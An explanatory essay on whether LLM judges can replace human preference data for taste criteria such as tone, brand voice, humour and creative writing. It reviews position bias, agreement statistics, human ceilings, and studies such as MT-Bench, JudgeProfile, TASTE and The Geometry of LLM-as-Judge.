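# When Model Judges Cannot Replace Human Preference Data: Tone, Brand Voice and Creative Writing

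## What does a model judge do, and what is it meant to replace?

A model judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades text, usually text written by another language model. Researchers often call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Until about 2023, the grading was done by people, who read two answers and picked the better one, or by formulas that counted how many words an answer shared with a reference text. Model judges now do much of this work. Some of it can be checked against facts, such as whether an answer contains the right date. Tone, brand voice (the recognisable way a company writes) and creative writing are harder to judge because the model has to predict what some group of people would like.

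### One verdict, step by step

To decide which of two chatbot answers is better, a program gives a model a prompt containing instructions, the user's original question and the two answers, labelled A and B. For example, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to judge impartially and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They also told it to ignore the order and length of the answers, explain its choice briefly, and end with A, B, or C for a tie. The program then reads the verdict from that letter.

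The judge then repeats the comparison with the answers swapped, because their order can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it picked the first and cited its greater detail. When they reversed the order, it picked the other answer, now first, and again cited greater detail. They counted a win only when the same answer won in both orders, and called anything else a tie. Shuffling the order at random requires only one comparison per pair and lets the bias average out over many pairs. On a deliberately hard test with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time. On the writing questions in that test, it did so 42% of the time.

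Newer models vary a good deal in how much the order of a pair affects their choices. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on the same pairs in both orders and measured how far each judge's choices differed from an even split between first and second place. The smallest difference was 0.2 percentage points and the largest was 19.

### Scores, rubrics and trained judges

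The procedure above is a pairwise comparison. A judge can also score one text at a time, say from 1 to 10, which takes far fewer judgments when there are many texts. Ranking 100 texts takes 100 scores, but 4,950 comparisons if every text is compared with every other. However, scores drift, and small differences between two good texts can disappear. The choice of scale also matters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six models and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The models' scores were closest to the students' on the 0–5 scale and furthest from them on the 0–10 scale.

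Either format can come with a rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge must apply. A rubric for a product announcement might require the price in the first paragraph and a friendly tone throughout. The judge returns a verdict on each item or weighs them all to reach a single verdict.

A reward model gets its standard in a different way. Nobody describes good writing to it in words. Its developers train it on pairs in which people have already picked a winner, and it learns to give each text a number, r, such that the winners get the higher numbers. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, trained such models on 43,827 pairs of short stories, with votes on the website Reddit as the record of what readers preferred. For each pair the training procedure computes a penalty,

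−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two stories get equal scores the penalty is 0.69; if the preferred story is two points ahead it drops to 0.13. Training adjusts the model to make the total penalty small. The finished reward model scores each text alone, as *JudgeBench* (2024) notes in contrasting it with pairwise judges, and whichever text has the higher score counts as preferred.

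Finally, a judge panel combines the verdicts of several model judges by vote or average. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) is an early proposal for one. A panel helps only to the extent that its judges do not all make the same mistakes.

### What people use human preferences for

Model judges are meant to replace human preference data, or records of which text people preferred. This data has several uses, and a judge may be good enough for one and useless for another.

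The most visible use of human preference data is ranking models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes for one, and only then learns which models they were. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) ranks models using 42,000 votes collected by June 2023. It uses the Elo system from chess, in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. A second use is training reward models, which developers then use to steer the training of chatbots. A third use, older than language models, is choosing between drafts, as when a marketing team shows people two versions of a headline and publishes the one readers prefer.

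The last use is checking the judges themselves. *Replacing Judges with Juries*, for instance, measures its model judges against Arena votes, which it treats as the truth. This is the use for which human data is hard to replace, although human and machine data are becoming harder to separate. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, model judges labelled preference pairs under the same guideline as the human annotators, with up to eight worked examples in the prompt.

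The main reason to replace human judges with models is to save money. Zheng and colleagues paid their raters $20 for judging 20 questions. Specialists cost far more. The roughly 3,000 judgements in *JudgmentBench* (2026) took them 242 hours, valued at an estimated $48,500. By contrast, the general-purpose language models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cost between $0.37 and $4.11 per thousand rubric judgements. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which concerns labelling hate speech, a human label cost 8.3 cents and a label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost a tenth of a cent.

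Speed also favors models. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how readers interpret the word "they", people needed one to two hours for every 100 examples, whereas a model takes seconds to minutes per example and can run around the clock. The study cautions that the price of a model call is not its full cost, which is true but does not close a gap of this size.

The third attraction is consistency, which calls for the most caution. Norman and colleagues had sixteen of their judges judge the same items repeatedly, and the average reliability between runs was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But the most repeatable judge, Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B at 0.992, was also the one that strayed 19 points towards one position, so it was consistently repeating the same mistake.

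*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) sorts the usual case for model judges into four assumptions: that they can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap. Figures on price and speed are relevant to the last two. The rest of the case depends on whether their verdicts match those people would have given.

### How one figure travelled

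The best-known evidence that a model judge can replace human raters comes from Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, with ten in each of eight categories, including mathematics, coding, writing and roleplay. They collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes on which was better, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time on the first question of each conversation, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The paper's summary reported over 80% agreement, the same level as between humans.

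That finding has held up on MT-Bench. When Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on it in spring 2026, agreement without ties was still between 79% and 85%. But the finding applies to a particular mixture of questions and answers. Only ten of the 80 questions were writing tasks, and Zheng and colleagues noted that they had combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict. Many of the pairs were also unevenly matched, since the six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant. Agreement between GPT-4 and people ranged from 70% where two models were close in quality to nearly 100% where one was far better.

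Little of this was repeated along with the headline number. Chehbouni and colleagues describe how early correlations with human ratings on a handful of benchmarks led people to adopt model judges for many other tasks. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Model judges appeared in under 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025, by which time human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked a judge against people. Even in healthcare, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies involved no human expert in validating the judge. Fein and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet systematically tested whether the agreement seen on chat answers carried over to creative writing.

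### Three ways to measure agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. It can make guessing look accurate. If responses A and B each win half the time, a judge that picks at random will still agree with the human on about half the pairs.

Kappa corrects for this. Its formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each party uses each label. On balanced pairs p_e is 0.5, so 73% agreement gives (0.73 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.46. The judge has covered a little under half the distance from coin-tossing to perfect agreement. A close relative, Krippendorff's alpha, does a similar job for more than two raters.

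Percentage agreement and kappa should be compared only when they describe the same items. Norman and colleagues compared 85% agreement on MT-Bench with a kappa of about 0.48 and attributed the gap to chance. Chance cannot explain all of it, because 85% agreement on balanced pairs would give a kappa of 0.70. Their percentages leave out ties, while their kappas appear to count them. Zheng and colleagues found 66% agreement with ties included, which would give a kappa of 0.49 if the three verdicts were equally common, so much of the gap comes from counting ties.

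Correlation suits scores better than choices. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether a judge's scores rise and fall with people's, but not whether they are the same. A judge that gives every text two points more than the human raters do correlates perfectly with them. Li and colleagues therefore prefer the intraclass correlation, which penalises such shifts. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses ordinary correlation as a first screen, then compares each judge's kappa with the 0.80 that human raters reached among themselves.

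### The human ceiling

That comparison with human raters matters more than the choice of formula. When people disagree, no judge can agree with all of them. The human ceiling is the highest agreement any judge could reach.

A perfect judge, one that always picks the majority's choice, agrees with a single rater more often than two raters agree with each other. Suppose that each rater independently sides with the majority with probability p, where p is between one half and 1. Two raters agree when both side with the majority or both go against it, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². The perfect judge agrees with a single rater with probability p, which is larger because only the rater can take the minority side.

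With p = 0.89, raters agree with each other about 80% of the time and the perfect judge scores 89%. This is close to MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues found that the human majority matched an individual rater on 90% to 91% of the untied votes. GPT-4's 85% was higher than the agreement between people but still below the ceiling. A judge can beat inter-human agreement without having better judgement than the humans, as long as it is less idiosyncratic than an individual rater.

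With p = 0.6, raters agree only 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and the perfect judge scores 60%, a kappa of just 0.20 on balanced pairs. Anyone who saw only that score would probably discard the judge and look for a stronger model, but no model could do better. Real collections of texts mix the two kinds of pair. If raters are unanimous on half the pairs and split 60 to 40 on the rest, they agree 76% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. These averages look respectable but hide how divided raters are on the second half.

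So far, agreement has meant agreement with a single rater. Many studies instead compare the judge with a group's majority vote, which raises the score because individual quirks cancel out. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), taking the majority of three human coders raised agreement with the models by 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people asked which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with each other 56% of the time, and the model judge matched their majority 72% of the time. The 72% is a good result, but part of the gap arises because the judge was compared with the majority and the people with each other. In graphic design, another matter of taste, a typical designer in *TASTE* (2026) sided with the majority of a five-person panel about 74% of the time, so the paper advises treating any model accuracy above 78% as suspect,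 most likely a sign that test answers had leaked into training.

A judge's low agreement with people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which deals with rubric violations in chatbot responses, the judge agreed with humans nearly as often as humans agreed with each other (86.7% of cases versus 88.9%, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.76). The evidence is less clear for emotional-support conversations. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.45 between human raters and, on one set of such conversations, about 0.40 between its judge and people. Although these figures are close, disagreement among raters may not fully explain the judge's low correlation, which fell to 0.15 under a measure that handles tied ratings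 properly.

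## What makes a criterion a matter of taste?

Suppose two raters disagree about whether a bank's draft letter to customers gives the right refund deadline. One of them is wrong, and the bank's refund policy will show which. If they disagree instead about whether the letter sounds friendly, there may be no document that settles the question, and it's possible that neither rater is wrong.

Philosophers use the term "faultless disagreement" for a dispute in which neither side is mistaken. Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, names basic taste and comedy as areas where people commonly think such disputes occur. In an example from *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, Bob says aubergines are tasty and Margaret says they are not. They seem to disagree, yet neither seems to be wrong about aubergines.

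Philosophers dispute whether faultless disagreement is possible. If aubergines are tasty, Margaret has apparently said something false, and if they aren't, Bob has. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel presents a simple argument that such disagreement is impossible, then rejects one of its premises in favour of a form of relativism, roughly the view that a claim can be true for Bob and false for Margaret. Evaluating text doesn't require settling this dispute. For that purpose, a criterion is a matter of taste if nobody can correct a person's judgement except by pointing to what people like. Friendliness is a matter of taste in this sense, while the refund deadline can be checked.

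### Evidence of a fact, or the fact itself

When a criterion is checkable, a human rater's verdict is evidence of a fact that someone could establish in another way. If nine out of ten raters overlook a wrong refund deadline, the refund policy still shows that the deadline is wrong. A model judge that catches the error has done better than the raters.

A criterion is a matter of taste when people's preferences are themselves the thing to be measured. If a bank wants a letter that its customers find friendly, and they find it cold, the letter has failed, and no other fact could show that it was friendly after all. A model judge cannot be more accurate than the customers about whether the letter is friendly, though it may predict their reaction better than another person would.

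If raters split 60 to 40 over a deadline, the bank should look it up, but the same split among customers over a letter's tone shows how their preferences differ. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that model judges tend to agree with one another more than people do, so using them on contested, subjective tasks risks losing disagreement that was worth recording.

The same opinion can settle whether a criterion is met or only be evidence about it, depending on who holds it. If the criterion is whether customers love a slogan, their opinion settles it. A copywriter who says that customers will love the slogan is making a prediction, which the customers can prove wrong. A model judge is also making a prediction, however good its judgments seem.

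### Why the people concerned have to validate the judge

The argument for keeping human preference data on taste criteria has four premises:

1. The target of the evaluation is what a particular group of people prefer.
2. A model judge can replace those people only if it predicts their preferences on the texts in question.
3. To show that it does, someone has to compare its verdicts with their preferences.
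4. The evidence of their preferences is their own verdicts, whether they give them as votes, ratings or purchases.

It follows that only their verdicts can show that the judge predicts them.

The first premise is the easiest to reject, because the target is sometimes a written standard, such as a brand guide, and a judge can check text against its rules. The fourth premise is slightly too strict, since the verdicts of similar people are also evidence, though weaker. But the argument does rule out some common substitutes for validation. A judge's persuasive explanations, consistency between runs and agreement with other models are not evidence about the people concerned unless someone has already linked them to those people's choices.

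A model can learn a stable preference from past verdicts. If a marketing director has picked the shorter, drier product description for two years, a model given those choices can probably predict the next one, so asking the director again would waste their time.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide decent evidence for this reply in *TIGER*. They had two PhD students each rate 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 requests. For each student, they trained a separate reward model on 320 of the requests and tested it on pairs of ideas from the other 80. It picked the idea the student had rated higher 77% of the time for one student and 80% for the other. Reward models trained on three language models' ratings of the same ideas predicted the students' choices only 46% to 67% of the time. The students' ratings clearly contained information that the language models' ratings lacked.

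But two students are a very small sample, and their tastes were similar, since a reward model trained on one student's ratings predicted the other's choices about 75% of the time. The researchers then used the reward models to train idea generators. Compared with ideas from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, one student preferred their own generator's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. Both results are close enough to 15 that they could be due to chance.

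Rating 2,000 ideas is a lot of work, but fewer examples can also help. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgements of pairs of chatbot answers from 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either answer or choose "neutral". Giving a model up to eight of one annotator's past judgements improved its accuracy in predicting that annotator's verdict on a new pair by up to 9.9 percentage points. The largest gains came from adding the annotator's spoken explanations of earlier choices. Adding records of what annotators had looked at on screen, and for how long, often made the predictions worse. Annotators who often chose "neutral" or departed from the consensus were harder to predict.

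The reply also depends on the word "stable". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many recorded preferences are not genuine. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains chatbots on such records.) Sixty years of survey research show that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and will make up a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. A genuine preference should stay the same when the person is asked again some weeks later or the question is reworded, and it should predict what the person chooses.

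Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two datasets was systematic and leaned in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a text was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. These judgements about harm don't show how unstable preferences about style are. They also accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But the warning also applies to words like "friendly", because annotators can each be consistent while using the same word for different things. Their example is "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

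So a vote is only evidence of a preference, and sometimes poor evidence. That is a reason to collect votes more carefully, for instance by asking some questions twice, but not a reason to think that a model would identify the preference more accurately. Training a model on past verdicts doesn't get around the original argument either. Gu and colleagues could report 77% and 80% only because they had the students' own ratings of ideas that the reward models had not seen. The reply does show, however, that people need not judge every text.

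### Seeing a quality and caring about it

People who prefer different texts may still see the same qualities in them. One customer picks the warmer letter and another picks the shorter one, but both could agree on which is warmer and which is shorter. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same is true of model judges. It split a verdict into perception (comparing two responses on one quality at a time) and prioritisation (deciding how much each quality matters).

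The researchers gave 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets to 21 models. The models came from seven families, including Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and DeepSeek, but not Claude or GPT. For every pair, each model picked an overall winner and the response with more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth, humour and factual accuracy. The researchers asked about each attribute separately, with the responses in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls. They counted an attribute verdict only if the model chose the same response both times.

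To find out what each judge cared about, they fitted a formula that predicts its overall choice from its attribute verdicts:

Pr(judge j picks A) ≈ σ(b_j + w_j · d_j)

Here d_j is the list of 87 attribute verdicts. Each verdict is +1 if response A has more of the attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge gave no consistent answer. The weights w_j are the judge's priorities, b_j is a constant, and σ is again the logistic function.

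In an invented example, letter A is warmer (+1) and letter B is more concise (−1). A judge that puts a weight of 2 on warmth and 1 on conciseness gets 2 − 1 = 1 and picks A with probability 0.73. A judge with the weights reversed gets 1 − 2 = −1 and picks A with probability 0.27. The judges agree on which letter is warmer and which is more concise, but they will often choose different winners because they weight those attributes differently.

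Real judges showed a similar pattern. Cao and colleagues left out the two smallest models, which chose whichever response was in position B about 80% of the time. When two of the remaining 19 judges picked the same winner, they agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons. When they picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9%, compared with 50% expected by chance. In one case the judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the first more insightful. Even when two judges had both resolved at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them, they picked different winners 14.5% of the time.

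One possible reason is that judges weight attributes differently. Each judge's fitted weights barely changed when the researchers refitted them on different halves of the data, but the average correlation between judges' weights was only 0.61. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. Refitting every judge's weights on one shared set of attribute verdicts left the correlation at about 0.58, so the weights differ even when the verdicts are the same.

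A small human study had a similar result. Seven people judged 23 pairs, including 21 on which the models had disagreed. On those 21, the raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. But the researchers had chosen cases with differences that were easy to inspect, and they asked about only two or three attributes for each. The study shows that people can agree on attributes and still disagree on the winner, but not how often this happens.

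If priorities are the problem, changing them should help. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on individual attributes but replaced its weights with ones learned from each dataset's reference labels, which record which response counts as better. On pairs held back for testing, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. RM-Bench contributed a large share of the gain because its style differences made the labels easy to predict. Without that dataset, the average gain was 3.99 points.

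The labels behind these figures came from people in nine of the datasets, AI models in two and benchmark rules in six, so the figures don't measure agreement with people alone. They still show why a judge needs to be told whose standard to apply. Choosing the more verbose response matches 79% of the labels in a dataset called Nectar but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K. Even a perfect measure of length wouldn't show whether length was wanted. The labels do show this, and reweighting uses them to learn the preference directly from past verdicts.

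The consensus on attributes is narrower than the 85.9% figure suggests. That figure covers only comparisons on which each judge gave the same answer in both orders, about 22% of the total for judges that chose different winners. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement drops to 69.5%. On matched items, single readings gave attributes no advantage, with judges agreeing on them 76.5% of the time and on overall winners 76.7% of the time. The overall choices never went through the two-order filter, so the headline comparison somewhat favors attributes. Judges seem to agree on the clear differences and much less on the rest.

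Priorities don't explain all the disagreement either. When the researchers replaced a judge's attribute verdicts with another model's, the formula's accuracy in predicting the judge's choices fell by 8.3 points. Replacing the judge's weights lowered it by only 2.3 points. The paper cautions that the two changes are not equal in size, but perception clearly still matters.

Agreement among judges is a bad test of whether a criterion is a matter of taste. When judges picked different winners, they agreed 96% of the time on which response was more verbose and 90% on which was warmer, but only 66% on which had the more correct final answer and 64% on which was more factually accurate. If two judges disagree about which answer is correct, there is usually a way to find out, and the judge that is wrong needs better knowledge rather than different priorities.

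### Two benchmarks for "research taste"

AI companies now talk about taste a great deal. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "a new core skill" in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), recommending an essay by Celine Nguyen in *Why We Like Things*, observes that many of the people who praise taste most loudly leave it largely undefined. Two benchmarks of taste in AI research, published two months apart, define it so differently that models do worse than people on one and better on the other.

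The first is *TASTE*, the AI Safety Taste Evaluation, which Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton published at Anthropic in August 2026. It is unrelated to the graphic-design dataset of the same name. *TASTE* tests whether a model can pick the research proposal that experienced AI safety researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

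At first the scores were nearly useless as labels, because one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, which is about chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues tested the revised scores against those of the other pair, who had taken no part in that discussion. Agreement across all confidence levels was 49%, so discussion alone did not help. But agreement was 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. The benchmark keeps only those preferences, and only where the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs, on which the estimated human agreement is 77%.

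The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. On those 18, models gave too much credit to the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. In *JudgeProfile*'s terms, this looks like a prioritisation mistake. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on these pairs.

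In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader fairly objected to the comparison with people, because the researchers had talked to each other before settling their labels and the models had not. The reply was that it might indeed be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The 77% figure also applies only to the filtered pairs, on which people were most likely to agree. A benchmark built this way measures the taste that researchers share and leaves out most of what they dispute.

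Much of the dispute may also not have been about taste. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement in the recorded discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Only 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. So more than half of the disagreements were about what a text meant or what was true, and somebody could be mistaken about those. *TASTE* uses the researchers' preferences as its scoring standard, but they are partly a stand-in for which research would turn out well.

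*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures that more directly. A model receives a research problem, such as choosing training data for a language model, and decides which experiments to run. A separate model, the same one in every run, writes the code and reports the results, which the first model uses to plan the next experiment. The run ends when the first model has used 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours have passed. The final score is how well what it built performs on a hidden test. At least two human experts attempted each of eight tasks under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

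The main measure is the compute multiplier. It is the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needs. If the expert baseline needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it beat the expert baseline, though by an uncertain margin.

Opus 5 performed near chance on *TASTE*, but its multiplier was 1.12, about level with the experts, on the four *TasteVal* tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn used for a further test. These results don't conflict, because *TasteVal* scores a choice of experiment by what happens next. An experiment can succeed even if every expert dislikes it, so the experts' judgement is at most evidence of a good choice. Jaffe and Sherburn also count choosing worthwhile problems as part of research taste, but their benchmark doesn't test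 it. When the further test hid the scoring method from Opus 5, its multiplier fell to 0.54. This hints that its taste depends on seeing a score, although four tasks were too few for the drop to be statistically significant.

Excelling on *TasteVal* therefore shows that a model has good judgement about experiments with measurable results, but not that it can predict what people like, which it must do to judge a text's tone.

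### A joke, a condolence note and a slogan

Most real texts have to meet both checkable and taste criteria. A joke for a company newsletter may have to stay under 50 words and avoid naming a client, and a judge can check both. Whether the joke is funny depends on the readers. The judges in *JudgeProfile* agreed about 95% of the time on which response had more humour, even when they chose different winners, but they found a consistent difference in humour in only about 11% of pairs. A response can also have more humour without being funnier, for example if it contains a long string of bad puns.

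*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgments of what is funny with people's, using 4,947 rounds from an online version of *Cards Against Humanity*, a party game in which a player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, picked the same card as the human player 13% to 18% of the time, where random choice would give 10%. Any two models agreed with each other 21% to 45% of the time, so they shared preferences that the players did not. Choosing the cards that were most popular with human players matched 19% of the choices, slightly more than any model did. Each round had only one player, so nobody knows how often a second person would have picked the same card, and that rate may also be low.

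Smaller studies of jokes have mixed results. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people agreed on only 31.7% of 60 pairs of jokes, and the model judge matched the human consensus on 58.3%. *HumorRank* (2026) used 90 pairs in which both jokes were meant to be good, and found no significant difference between how often one of its model judges agreed with people and how often people agreed with each other. With only 90 pairs, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

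Some details in a condolence note can be checked, such as the dead person's name and their relationship to the reader. Getting either wrong would ruin the note, however kind the rest of it was. The judges in *JudgeProfile* agreed about 90% of the time on which response was warmer or more empathetic, even when they preferred different responses. That agreement could help a writer find the warmer of two drafts, but it would not establish how much warmth the reader wants from, say, a distant colleague. One grieving person may welcome a long, personal note that another would find intrusive. The reader's verdict is the one that counts, but it would be unkind to ask them to compare drafts. A judge would have to rely on what other bereaved people have preferred, and could be wrong about this reader.

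A slogan is easier to test because the company can show two versions to customers and count what they buy. Sales can settle whether the copywriter or the model judge predicted customers' choices correctly, but those choices are still the evidence for the slogan's quality. Other requirements can be checked without customers, such as a six-word limit or a ban on claims that the product can't support. Originality falls between these two kinds of requirement. When the judges in *JudgeProfile* picked different winners, they agreed only 69% of the time on which response had the more original phrasing. A company that asks for an "original" slogan may therefore get a different winner from each judge, and it would still need to find out whether its customers care about originality.

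## How does agreement with people change from one kind of criterion to another?

If taste criteria are harder for model judges than checkable ones, the same judges scoring the same texts should agree with people less on taste. The most useful evidence comes from studies where the same judges and people score the same texts on several criteria. Comparing separate studies is a poor test, because a study of poems and a study of software bugs usually also differ in their judges, raters and scoring.

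### The same judges on three criteria

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied 1,182 chatbot answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models (GPT-4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) scored every answer on three criteria. "Task quality" is whether the answer does what the question requires, which the researchers treat as verifiable. "Linguistic acceptability" is whether a native speaker would find the answer grammatical and natural. "Hallucinations" is a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer contains unsupported content.

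On task quality, the average correlation between a judge and a person was 0.42, compared with 0.47 between two people, so the judges reached 88% of the human level. On linguistic acceptability they reached only 58% (0.21 compared with 0.36), and on hallucinations 66% (0.24 compared with 0.36). The gap between task quality and the other two criteria appeared in all three subject areas.

The 88% looks less impressive on other measures. On weighted kappa, which also penalises a judge for scoring consistently higher or lower than people do, the judges reach 73% of the human level on task quality and 52% and 56% on the other two criteria. A judge could also, in principle, correlate with a human rater more closely than two raters correlate with each other. Suppose a perfect judge knew the average score that a large crowd of similar raters would give each answer. If individual raters stray from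 that average independently, the judge's correlation with one rater would be the square root of the correlation between two raters, which is 0.69 for task quality and 0.60 for the other two criteria. The judges therefore had plenty of room to improve on all three.

All five models are well behind today's best, which might agree more closely with people. But general weakness wouldn't explain why the five agreed with people so much more closely on one criterion than on the others.

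### What happens when the judges are averaged

On linguistic acceptability, two model judges agreed with each other as closely as two people did, with a correlation of 0.36 in both cases, but the judges agreed with people much less. The judges seem to share a standard that differs from people's. If so, averaging several judges will cancel out their individual biases but not the one they share.

Mukherjee and colleagues test this by turning correlations into angles. They treat a rater's 1,182 scores on one criterion as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each answer. Once each rater's average score has been subtracted, the angle θ between two arrows depends only on the correlation r:

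cos θ = |r|

If each rater's scores are drawn as an arrow, two raters' arrows are 0° apart when their scores have a correlation of 1, and 90° apart when the correlation is 0. For a single criterion, the angle carries the same information as the correlation, but it makes averaging easier to picture. The average of the judges' arrows will be close to the people's arrow if the judges' arrows scatter on all sides of it, but if they all lean to one side, the average will too.

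Any judge looks better against a group's average than against one person. On task quality, the judges' correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.52 when the target is the three-person average, which would seem to put them above the 0.47 between individual people. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set aside one rater at a time, averaged the other two, and compared both the judges and the set-aside rater with that average. They call this a matched reference. The table shows the resulting angles, where smaller is better.

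| Criterion | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | Estimated limit | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 55.5° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 56.4° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 71.2° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 69.1° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 63.8° |

Two judges averaged together came closer to the reference than one person did on task quality, but even five judges did worse than one person on the other two criteria. Each added judge helped about 0.6 times as much as the one before. The "estimated limit" is the result this pattern predicts for an unlimited number of similar judges. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that averaging moves the scores only as far as the judges' shared axis (the direction in which they all lean).

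There is good evidence that the judges lean the same way, but the limits are extrapolated from only five models. On hallucinations, the estimated limit misses the human figure by less than one degree, which is too little to show that no panel of these judges could match a person. However, matching one person is a low standard for an average of five judges.

Training didn't remove the difference either. The researchers trained three models on human ratings from a second dataset, of medical advice in three Indian languages. Before training, the models gave almost every answer a similar score. Afterward, their scores varied about as widely as people's, but their average correlation with people rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

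### Checkable criteria can go badly too

Mukherjee and colleagues class hallucinations as a subjective criterion, alongside linguistic acceptability. That is questionable, because hallucinations can largely be checked. For example, someone can look up whether an answer correctly lists the documents a bank needs to open an account. So the low correlation may mean that either the judges or the people missed errors the other group caught.

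Linguistic acceptability combines grammar, which has rules, with naturalness, which depends on what sounds right to native speakers. None of the three criteria measures simply what people like, so the study doesn't isolate taste. It does show that model judges agreed less with people on the criteria where people agreed less with each other. The researchers also devised a measure of how varied the raters' disagreements were, and it distinguished task quality from the other two criteria before any model had scored anything. But they acknowledge that they couldn't separate its effect from that of ordinary agreement between raters.

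The grading-scale experiment by Li and colleagues gave similar results. It used 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. On the 0–5 scale, the intraclass correlation between the models' average score and the students' was 0.91 for whether two sentences mean the same thing, 0.89 for moral choices and 0.86 for toxic language. It was much lower for summaries (0.58), answers to MT-Bench's open-ended questions (0.52) and TruthfulQA, a benchmark about facts that people often get wrong (0.57).

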